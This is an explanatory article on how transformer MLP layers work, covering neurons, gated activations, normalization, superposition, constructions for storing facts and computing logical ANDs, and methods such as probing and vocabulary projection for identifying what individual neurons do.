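# Basic operations of transformer MLP layers and how they combine

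## What does an MLP layer do?

An MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, is one of the two kinds of block in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The other is attention. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a network of simple units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a nonlinear function. Most early study focused on attention, although it has fewer parameters (the numbers that training sets). In each layer of a typical transformer, attention has 4d² parameters and the MLP has 8d², where d is the length of the vectors the model works on (Geva, Schuster et al., 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) explained in some detail how very small transformers work, but only with the MLP layers removed.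 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues called this a major weakness, and said they left the layers out partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far".

### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, and its English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. These vectors had 512 entries in that first system and can have tens of thousands in large models.

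From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, and each block computes something and adds it on. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update that one layer makes at one position as a plain sum:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

("Layer 5" of a model usually means the fifth pair of attention and MLP blocks, but "the MLP layer" means only the MLP block within a pair.) The running vector is the residual stream, which does no processing itself. A block "reads" from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block writes something that cancels it.

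Attention moves information between positions. The block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, computes a vector from each of these positions, and adds the weighted sum of the vectors to the current position. Later positions get no weight because the model has to predict what comes there.

An MLP layer applies the same function, with the same weights, to the vector at each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. The weights differ from layer to layer. If a sentence contains "river" and later "bank", the MLP layer at "bank" can use information about "river" only if an attention head has already copied it into the residual stream at "bank".

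### The output as a sum over neurons

Inside the MLP layer are the neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron has a reading weight r, which is a vector of length d, and a writing weight w, which is another. Its activation a is a single number, and the output of the whole layer is the sum of the writing weights, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

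aᵢ = f(rᵢ · x + cᵢ)

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b

Here x is the layer's input vector, the dot is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results), and f is the activation function. The constants c and b are called biases, and many recent models leave them out. With n = 4d neurons, the reading weights and the writing weights each contain 4d² numbers, giving the total of 8d². Geva and colleagues call the reading weights keys and the writing weights values because they view the layer as a kind of memory.

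In a small example, the residual stream is the three-dimensional vector x = (2, −1, 1), and a neuron has reading weight r = (1, 1, 1), writing weight w = (0, 1.5, −0.5) and no bias. The activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's reading is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so its activation is also 2. It adds 2 × (0, 1.5, −0.5) = (0, 3, −1) to the residual stream, which becomes (2, 2, 0). If x were (−2, −1, 1) instead, the reading would be −2 and the activation 0, so the neuron would leave the stream unchanged.

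A real layer adds up many such terms. In the 16-layer ReLU model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input gave 10 to 50 per cent of each layer's 4,096 neurons an activation above zero. So a layer's output at one position is usually a mixture of several hundred writing weights and is rarely determined by a single neuron.

### Activation functions and gates

Without the nonlinear function, the reading and writing steps would combine into one matrix multiplication, and the layer could not apply one rule to high readings and another to low ones.

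Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which turns an input z into max(0, z). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced a smoother function, GELU, in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. BERT and the Vision Transformer use GELU. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) found a third function, Swish, by automated search and described it in *Searching for Activation Functions*. Swish multiplies z by sigmoid(βz), where the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the usual setting, Swish is the same as SiLU, a name common in code.

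| Reading z | ReLU | GELU | Swish (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

GELU and Swish are close to ReLU for large pre-activations, so the common habit of treating them as ReLU with rounded corners does little harm there. Just below zero, however, both functions are slightly negative, so a neuron writes a small amount in the reverse direction. In an image network trained with Swish, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a large percentage of pre-activations fell between −5 and 0.

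Most current open models go a step further and give each neuron two reading weights. This is the gated neuron. One reading, the gate, passes through the activation function; the other, the linear reading, does not; and the activation is their product:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (rᵢ · x)

where g is the gate's weight vector and r now belongs to the linear reading. The name for this form is SwiGLU, and with GELU in place of Swish it is GeGLU. Both come from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated layer has three weight matrices where the older kind has two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count equal. (Program code often calls the three the gate, up and down projections, the last being the writing weights.) He trained otherwise identical models to fill in missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity, an error measure for which lower is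 better, came to 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. These are single full-length runs, but repeated shorter runs of the same model varied by only about 0.01 or less, so a gap of 0.04 is hard to put down to luck. As for why gating helps, Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, a paper of 2026 with that title, still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

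The gain was enough to change common practice. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports that the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi models it studied use SwiGLU, and that the Gemma models use GeGLU. DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 also use SwiGLU. However, much of what researchers know about neurons comes from ungated models such as GPT-2, and does not automatically apply to gated models.

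One reason is that a gated neuron can subtract its writing weight as well as add it, because the linear reading may be negative while the gate is open. A ReLU neuron can only add its writing weight. Suppose the neuron in the example is gated, with (1, 1, 1) as the gate's weight and (0, 1, 0) as the linear reading weight. The gate reading is still 2, and Swish(2) is about 1.76, but the linear reading is −1, so the activation is about −1.76. The neuron now writes about (0, −2.64, 0.88), the opposite direction from before. Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both the linear reading weight and the writing weight does not change the neuron's behavior. We therefore cannot tell from a gated neuron's writing weight alone whether the neuron promotes a direction or suppresses it.

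### Normalization and the unembedding

The vector that a neuron reads is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and usually adds a learned shift. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm:

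RMSNorm(x) = gain × x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

RMSNorm did about as well as LayerNorm in tests and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use it.

After normalization, a neuron's reading depends on the angle between the residual vector and the reading weight, not on the residual vector's length. In the example, RMS(x) = √(6/3) ≈ 1.41, so with a gain of 1 the normalized vector is about (1.41, −0.71, 0.71), and the neuron's reading is 1.41 instead of the unnormalized 2. Doubling the residual vector to (4, −2, 2) leaves the reading at 1.41. A block that writes a long vector in one direction therefore weakens every later reading of the directions at right angles to it, even though it leaves the components in those directions unchanged.

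The original transformer normalized the sum after each block added its output. In the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues describe, each block starts by normalizing the copy of the residual stream that it reads, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. Researchers who study weights directly usually fold the normalization's gain into the block's input weights and ignore the varying scale. This is convenient and causes few problems for questions about direction.

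After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a prediction. It normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized vector and u is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

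Suppose the example model has only two tokens, A with u = (0, 1, 0) and B with u = (1, 0, 1), and ignore normalization. Before the ReLU neuron adds its output, A scores −1 and B scores 3, so A has a probability of about 2 per cent. The neuron's direct effect on a token's score is its activation times w · u, which is 2 × 1.5 = 3 for A and 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for B. Both tokens then score 2, and A's probability rises to 50 per cent. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct effect of every neuron in a large model can be calculated the same way, up to the scaling by normalization. This calculation leaves out indirect effects, and a neuron in an early layer may affect the model's output mainly through later blocks that take its output as input.

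### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. Rai and colleagues suggest that the features of the token "dog" might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the residual stream or in the space of a layer's activations. The further the vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

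According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it seems to be rare in large language models for a feature to have a neuron of its own. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

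Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is a proposed explanation. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that overlap slightly. Five directions spread evenly over a flat plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 31 per cent of whatever lies along its neighbour. This interference matters little if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained on artificial data, represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse enough.

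Polysemantic neurons alone are still weak evidence for superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles in a space of two neurons, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the space has enough dimensions for both and the features don't overlap. Researchers disagree about how much polysemanticity should count against describing a model neuron by neuron.

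### Motifs, and three claims about a neuron

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together account for some behaviour. Researchers often test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many texts, and seeing how the output changes. Setting the example neuron's activation to zero returns the residual stream to (2, −1, 1) and lowers token A's probability from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

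A motif is a pattern of reading, computing and writing that recurs across neurons, layers or models. Elhage and colleagues looked for motifs in small transformers, hoping to recognize them in large ones. MLP neurons that write roughly the reverse of the direction they read could be an example, if they appear in many models.

Statements about what a neuron "does" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the neuron responds to something, for instance that its activation is high on dates. A researcher can establish this by running text through the model and recording activations, without looking at the writing weight. Activations alone don't reveal the neuron's effect, because two neurons with identical reading weights and opposite writing weights respond to the same texts but add opposite vectors to the layer's output.

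Claiming that the neuron performs an operation means saying how its output depends on its input, for example "when the text contains a date, the neuron adds the direction for a year". This requires considering the reading weights, the activation function and the writing weight together.

Whether the model uses the neuron's operation for a behaviour, such as answering questions about when things happened, depends on the rest of the network. A later block may cancel what the neuron wrote, no later block may read that direction, or a hundred other neurons may write much the same thing. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, by ablation or some similar change, and measure the behaviour. A drop in accuracy after ablation shows that the behaviour depended on the neuron, but it does not identify the operation.

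Interpretability researchers have often conflated these claims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers built up a rich catalogue of the information present in model activations between 2016 and 2019. It is still important to ask what can be concluded from the presence of information alone. Rai and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing which features a model encodes from knowing how it extracts them from the input or what it does with them.

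## What can a few neurons compute in principle?

A researcher can pick a neuron's weights by hand and then work out exactly what the neuron computes. Examples built this way show which operations one MLP layer can perform and how many neurons each one uses.

### Logical gates

Suppose x and y are two readings that equal 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A single ReLU neuron computes whether both features are present:

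x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

A neuron can detect whether two features, each 0 or 1, are both present by adding them with a bias of −1. The result is 1 if both are present. Otherwise it is 0 or −1, and ReLU outputs 0. For example, an attention head might write a direction for "the previous token is New" at the position of the token "York". A neuron whose reading weight is the sum of that direction and the direction for "York" can then respond to the pair, and its writing weight can be a direction for the city.

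Small changes give other gates. ReLU(x − y) is 1 only for x without y, and an AND of k features needs a bias of −(k − 1). OR takes two neurons with the same reading weight:

x OR y = ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

Doubling the second term gives exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one of the features is present. No cutoff on a weighted sum of x and y can separate those cases from the others, so exclusive OR needs a nonlinear function.

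Real readings are rarely exactly 0 or 1. If x and y are each off by at most ε, the output of the AND neuron is off by at most 2ε. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) therefore counts a feature as properly represented only if some weighted sum of the activations is within a small ε of the feature's value on every input. A looser standard would require only that the weighted sum be higher whenever the feature is present than whenever it is absent. The gap between the two cases could then be so small that a little noise would flip a gate.

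### Thresholds and intervals

A ReLU neuron's activation keeps growing with its reading, so one neuron is not a yes-or-no detector. Two neurons with the same reading weight make one:

step(z) = 2 × ReLU(z − 5) − 2 × ReLU(z − 5.5)

This is 0 up to z = 5 and rises to 1 at z = 5.5. After that, the two terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. A sharper step needs larger writing weights. If the rise happens over a width of 0.01 in z instead of 0.5, the weights have magnitude 100, and any error in z on the slope is also multiplied by 100.

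A step up followed by a step down detects an interval. For whole numbers from 3 to 6, four neurons are enough:

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(z − 6) + ReLU(z − 7)

| z | First term | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | −6 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

To detect only the number 5, we can merge the two middle neurons into one, which gives ReLU(z − 4) − 2 × ReLU(z − 5) + ReLU(z − 6). A sum of such peaks, each with its own height, reproduces any table of values over the whole numbers. Neighbouring peaks share neurons, so this takes about one neuron per number in the table. GELU and Swish round off the corners, but larger reading weights and correspondingly smaller writing weights make them as sharp as necessary.

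### Multiplication

A pair of gated neurons can multiply two readings exactly, whatever their size or sign. Call the gate reading a and the linear reading b. The pair's other neuron has both reading weights reversed and the same writing weight, so the two activations add up to

Swish(a) × b + Swish(−a) × (−b) = ab

The identity holds because Swish(a) = a × sigmoid(a). The left side is therefore ab × (sigmoid(a) + sigmoid(−a)), and the two sigmoids always sum to 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, the two activations are about 5.28 and 0.72, which sum to 6. The identity also holds for GeGLU, because Φ(a) + Φ(−a) = 1. A single gated neuron approximates ab well only when a is large and positive. With a = −2 and b = 3, it gives about −0.72 instead of −6.

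Both neurons take the normalized vector as input, so the product is divided by RMS(x)². If the outputs of other blocks double the residual stream's RMS, the same two components give a product a quarter as large.

An ungated neuron applies its function to a single weighted sum, so a product has to come from squares:

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

Near zero, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is close to 0.8z². Four GELU neurons that take a + b, a − b and their negatives as inputs can therefore approximate the product ab. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, they give 0.0575 instead of 0.06. For a = 2 and b = 3, they give 1.35 instead of 6, because GELU is nearly linear far from zero. Dividing the inputs by 10 and multiplying the output by 100 brings the result to 5.75, but also multiplies any error in the activations by 100.

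ReLU has no curved part, so the same four neurons with ReLU can only give the smaller of a and b when both are positive, which is 2 in this example. Using about ten ReLU neurons to approximate each square, with a bend at every whole number, gives the product to within 0.07 as long as a + b and a − b stay between −5 and 5. An ungated layer can therefore multiply, but compared with a gated layer, which needs only two neurons, it needs more neurons, covers a smaller range or is less precise. This matters in practice because some trained networks use products to add numbers.

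### Lookup tables

Neurons can act as a lookup table, which requires no arithmetic on the input. Each neuron's reading weight matches one input, and its writing weight is the answer for that input. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, write out a complete layer of this kind, which predicts the next token from the current one. It has one neuron for each token in the vocabulary, whose reading weight is that token's embedding. If the embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the current token gives its own neuron an activation of 1 and leaves the rest at 0.

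The writing weight is the sum of all the unembedding vectors, each multiplied by the logarithm of the probability that its token comes next. The unembedding matrix then turns these logarithms into scores. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, this layer can only lower a token's score. A token with probability 0.1 gets −2.3, and one with probability zero would get minus infinity, so Wang and Sato replace zero with a small positive number.

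Geva and colleagues' account of trained layers as key-value memories has the same form. However, storing facts this way is very wasteful. With d = 4,096, an ungated neuron has 8,192 weights, but picking one of 50,000 answers takes less than 16 bits.

### More facts than neurons

Most theoretical work defines a fact as a pair of vectors, a key and its answer. A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any other. The output need not equal the answer's vector, so the layer can store facts with fewer parameters.

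If each of F facts can have any of V answers, there are Vᶠ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log V bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the number of parameters needed to store the facts must therefore grow at least as fast as F log V.

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) start with a single d × d matrix and no neurons. The matrix is a sum of terms, one per fact, each of which turns that fact's key into its answer. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives the right answer at full strength, plus a little of every other answer in proportion to the overlap between that answer's key and the given key. If all the vectors have length 1 and random directions, each unwanted term changes a competing answer's score by about 1/d, with a random sign. N such terms add up to noise of about √N/d, compared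 with 1 for the right answer. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 facts, the noise is typically about 0.1.

So the matrix can store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. Storing this many requires some keys to overlap, since at most d keys can be at right angles to each other. The proof assumes that the vectors are independent and uniformly random on a sphere, and that no two keys share an answer. If keys can share answers, the capacity may fall to about d.

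An MLP layer with m neurons can do the same with about m × d facts, again up to logarithmic factors and for random vectors. In the construction that Nichani and colleagues sketch, the reading weights are random, and each neuron's writing weights are a mixture of all the answers, weighted by how the neuron responds to their keys, so no neuron stands for a particular fact. The layer's output is roughly a sum of all the answers, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the input key, raised to a power k. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, so the unwanted answers interfere much less.

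The logarithmic factors are large, though. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the proven size of this construction as F log¹² V parameters, which is log¹¹ V times the theoretical minimum. For 50,000 answers, log¹¹ V is over 10¹¹, using the natural logarithm. In experiments the construction needed far fewer parameters than that, but still 5 to 150 times as many as the one that Dugan and colleagues propose.

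Their own method uses the gates. In the simplest case, every key has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Neuron i has a ReLU gate that reads only position i, so only the gate for the position with the 1 opens. In each other position j, the neuron's linear reading weight has minus the number to be stored for the pair (i, j). For example, to store 7 for i = 2 and j = 3 in four dimensions, neuron 2 has −7 in the third place of its linear reading weight. The key is (0, 1, −1, 0), so the neuron's activation is 1 × (−7) × (−1) = 7. Each neuron stores a number for every possible j, so d neurons store d(d − 1) numbers. With d = 1,000, that is 999 numbers per neuron.

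For other keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. The output then depends linearly on the remaining reading weights, so they can find the right values by solving a system of linear equations. To store answers that are vectors, they use a random projection to compress each one to about log V numbers, which the writing weights expand again. The method works for almost any set of keys. The MLP size it needs depends on how well a dot product can distinguish the answers, measured by a quantity ρ that is small when the answers are close together. The same ρ also predicted how large a trained MLP had to be to store a given number of facts, with R² above 0.97, so this part of the theory does seem to apply to trained layers.

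Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler construction for gated neurons without a nonlinear gate function, so that each activation is just the product of two random readings. They prove that the right answer leads every competitor by at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

if the keys and answers are spread evenly in all directions, where C is a constant. Setting C to 1 for illustration, a layer with d = 1,000 and 4,000 neurons could hold about 300,000 facts, or 75 per neuron.

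| Construction | Parameters for F facts with F possible answers, up to a constant | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any model | F log F | Fixed number of bits per parameter |
| One neuron per fact | d × F | No special coincidences among the keys; ρ above zero |
| Nichani and colleagues | F log¹² F | Random keys and answers on a sphere |
| Dugan and colleagues | F log F / ρ² | No special coincidences among the keys; ρ above zero |
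| Garcia and colleagues | F log F | Evenly spread keys and answers |

Storing a fact in an MLP does not guarantee that a transformer can use it. Attention supplies the key, usually mixed with information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues placed MLPs that already stored a full set of facts in a one-layer transformer, and found that the model answered reliably only once the right answer's lead was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues report a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how easily a transformer can use them. Nichani and colleagues prove that one layer of attention can store facts in its own weights, instead of in an MLP, if it has enough parameters.

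Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten as a memory of examples, in which the output is a sum of stored outputs, each weighted by how similar its example is to the input. The result needs only a mild condition on the examples and holds whatever the MLP computes. It is useful for calculating capacity, but it isn't evidence that a layer in a language model works by looking up facts.

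### Many ANDs in superposition

Logic also requires many neurons if each operation has its own. A set of 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, so a layer with one AND neuron per pair would be far wider than those in real models. Hänni and colleagues show that far fewer neurons can be enough if few features are present at once.

In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. The average activation of all the neurons that read both feature 4 and feature 9 indicates whether both features are present. If they are, each of these neurons has an activation of at least 1. If feature 4 is present with feature 30 instead, the average should be 0, but any neuron in the group that also reads feature 30 has an activation of 1. If one neuron in twenty does, the average is 0.05.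 This is computation in superposition, in which every neuron takes part in many ANDs and the results are somewhat noisy.

The theorem assumes that each feature is either present or absent and has its own input, and that at most s features are present at once, where s stays fixed as the number of features m grows. Under these assumptions, it guarantees the AND of every pair of features to within ε. The proof uses about (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. This number grows more slowly than the number of pairs, but ignoring constant factors and taking ε = 0.1, it is smaller only above roughly 400,000 features.

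If the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons needed rises to about √m for fixed s and ε, up to logarithmic factors. Noise builds up when such layers are stacked, so for deep networks Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers, which raises the width to about m^(2/3). They also allow the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all the pairwise ANDs, provided that the inputs are sparse and have about the same length. Some weighted sum of the activations recovers each AND, even if no later block uses it. They rightly warn that finding a feature in a layer's activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

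In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use a counting argument to limit how many ANDs a network can compute. They consider an architecture that can compute any list of ANDs, in a given order, if it has the right parameters. Different lists need different parameters, and there are so many lists of length M that the parameters must contain on the order of M log M bits. A square weight matrix for n neurons has n² entries, so with a fixed number of bits per entry and a fixed number of layers, n must be at least on the order of √(M log M). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs.

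This holds for any activation function, even if only two inputs are ever present at once and even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Representing M features takes only about log M dimensions, so it requires far fewer resources than computing them.

The result of Hänni and colleagues, in which √m neurons compute about m²/2 ANDs, doesn't break this limit. The layer always computes the same list of ANDs, one for every pair, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. The weights that read off each AND are also outside the layer and don't count towards its size.

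Adler and Shavit come close to their own limit with a network that gives exact answers using on the order of √M × log M neurons and a constant number of layers. When each input takes part in few ANDs, they assign every AND a random set of neurons and send both of its inputs to that set. The sets overlap slightly, and the network removes the resulting noise by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. At most two features may be present at once. Allowing v features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of v × 2ᵛ × log m, and v × 2ᵛ is 10,240 for v = 10. We therefore learn little from the construction about inputs with dozens of active features, which may well be the normal case in text.

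### Possible weights and trained weights

All these constructions show that weights with a certain effect exist, but not that training finds them. Training can find at least some of them. One step of gradient descent, the usual training method, produces Nichani and colleagues' matrix memory. When they trained small MLPs to store associations, capacity also grew with m × d, as their theorem predicts. Adler and Shavit report that later work found small trained networks that use their method of assigning each AND a set of neurons.

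A constructed MLP and a trained one can work differently even when their growth rates match. The most efficient construction by Garcia and colleagues needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts, so the trained MLP must use something that the construction lacks.

For logic, Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested the question directly by training small ReLU networks to compute all the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at a time. The networks did not learn the sparse random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Instead, every neuron read every input, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs:

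| Inputs present | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from the other inputs. When about ten or more inputs were present at once, some networks output a multiple of the two inputs' sum instead of AND. These are toy networks, with a separate input for each feature and a very large output matrix, so language models may well learn something else. Even when Newgas gave a network 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, the network did not learn to use a separate neuron for each AND.

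## How is a neuron's operation identified and tested?

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron, N, in a middle layer of a model with gated MLPs promotes plural verbs. After "The parents", N should increase the plural margin, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". N and its numbers are hypothetical, but researchers use the methods below on real neurons. Some methods can show only that N is active on certain text, others that its weights could promote plural verbs, and others that the model relies on N to choose them.

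### Activations

The simplest method is to run a few million tokens of text through the model, record N's activation at every token and read the passages where it is highest. If the highest activations fall on plural subjects, such as "parents" in "The parents", they support the claim. If they fall on plural verbs, they probably don't, because the verb is already in the text and the model has to predict the word after it.

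The top 20 activations in 2 million tokens cover only one token in 100,000. N may respond to something quite different at moderate strength, and its top passages may share some other property, such as mentioning groups of people.

In sparse probing, the researcher chooses a concept and looks for neurons whose activations predict it. For example, the researcher labels the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, this finds the neuron that best separates the two groups. A layer has thousands of neurons, and one of them may separate the training sentences by chance, so the researcher must measure accuracy on new sentences. High accuracy there still shows only that the information is present in the activations.

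Language models can also write the explanations. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from text that activated them. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6 per cent of the neurons had explanations that scored this high. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted its explanation, and 50 per cent of the phrases that activated it fitted the explanation. One neuron supposedly responded to days of the week. It was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was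 also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Such errors did not show up in the scores because each score was based on only ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If 0.1 per cent of passages contain "2001", five random passages have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one that does. However, the audit may be somewhat too strict because it counted any activation above zero, and an explanation that is wrong about a neuron's weak activations can still be right about its strong ones.

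The audit also shows that a probe may reveal little when it can use many neurons. A linear probe reached an F1 score of 0.73 with 16 neurons whose explanations resembled the one under test, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. (F1 combines the two percentages above into one number, and the best value is 1.) For single neurons, the gap was much wider, at 0.60 against 0.29.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected behaviour using activation patching, which means copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". If certain neurons represent the tense, copying their activations from a sentence with a different tense should change the verb. On most tasks, the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations had no more effect than random ones. Neurons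 whose activations correlated with the concept had far more effect, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of them accounted for 80 per cent of it. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour, so it would be surprising if N alone controlled verb number.

### Weights

N's weights show what it could do to the prediction before the model processes any text. Vocabulary projection, which covers only N's direct effects, takes the dot product of its writing weight with every token's unembedding vector. If "are", "were" and "have" get the highest values and "is", "was" and "has" the lowest, a positive activation directly raises the plural margin, and a negative activation, which is possible because N is gated, lowers it.

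It is easy to see a theme in a list of top tokens, so a measure of how sharply the projection singles out a few tokens is useful. Kurtosis is one such measure:

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a token's number in the projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. If N gives 50 out of 50,000 tokens the number 1 and the rest 0, the kurtosis is about 995.

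*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested kurtosis on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. But kurtosis does not depend on what the tokens mean or whether N promotes or suppresses them, so 50 unrelated tokens or 50 suppressed tokens would also give a kurtosis of 995.

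Many neurons have low kurtosis, perhaps because their weights mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate them. It reflects the weight vector w to get a new vector v of the same length, and uses gradient descent to find the reflection that minimizes

−λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, the cosine keeps v close to the neuron's real weight, and the constant λ balances the two. Each v that ROTATE finds is a "vocabulary channel". ROTATE then masks the tokens that stand out most in v's projection and searches again, typically 50 times per weight vector. Without the masking, almost every search finds the same channel. ROTATE also excludes poorly trained tokens with extreme embeddings from the start, because they would dominate the kurtosis.

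Splitting a neuron's weights this way can explain behaviour that looks incoherent. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The gate has a channel for "negative" and another for "until", so it opens in both cases. The linear reading is 1.76 in the technical example and −2.25 in the "until" example, and its sign determines whether the neuron promotes words like "positive" or words like "until" and "wait". N might also have a channel for plural verbs alongside several unrelated ones.

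Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether text matching a ROTATE channel's description activated the neuron more strongly than neutral text. It did for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17 to 25 per cent by chance. The figure was 33 to 49 per cent for features from sparse autoencoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to reproduce their own input. ROTATE did better than sparse autoencoders, but a large share of its channels failed this fairly mild test.

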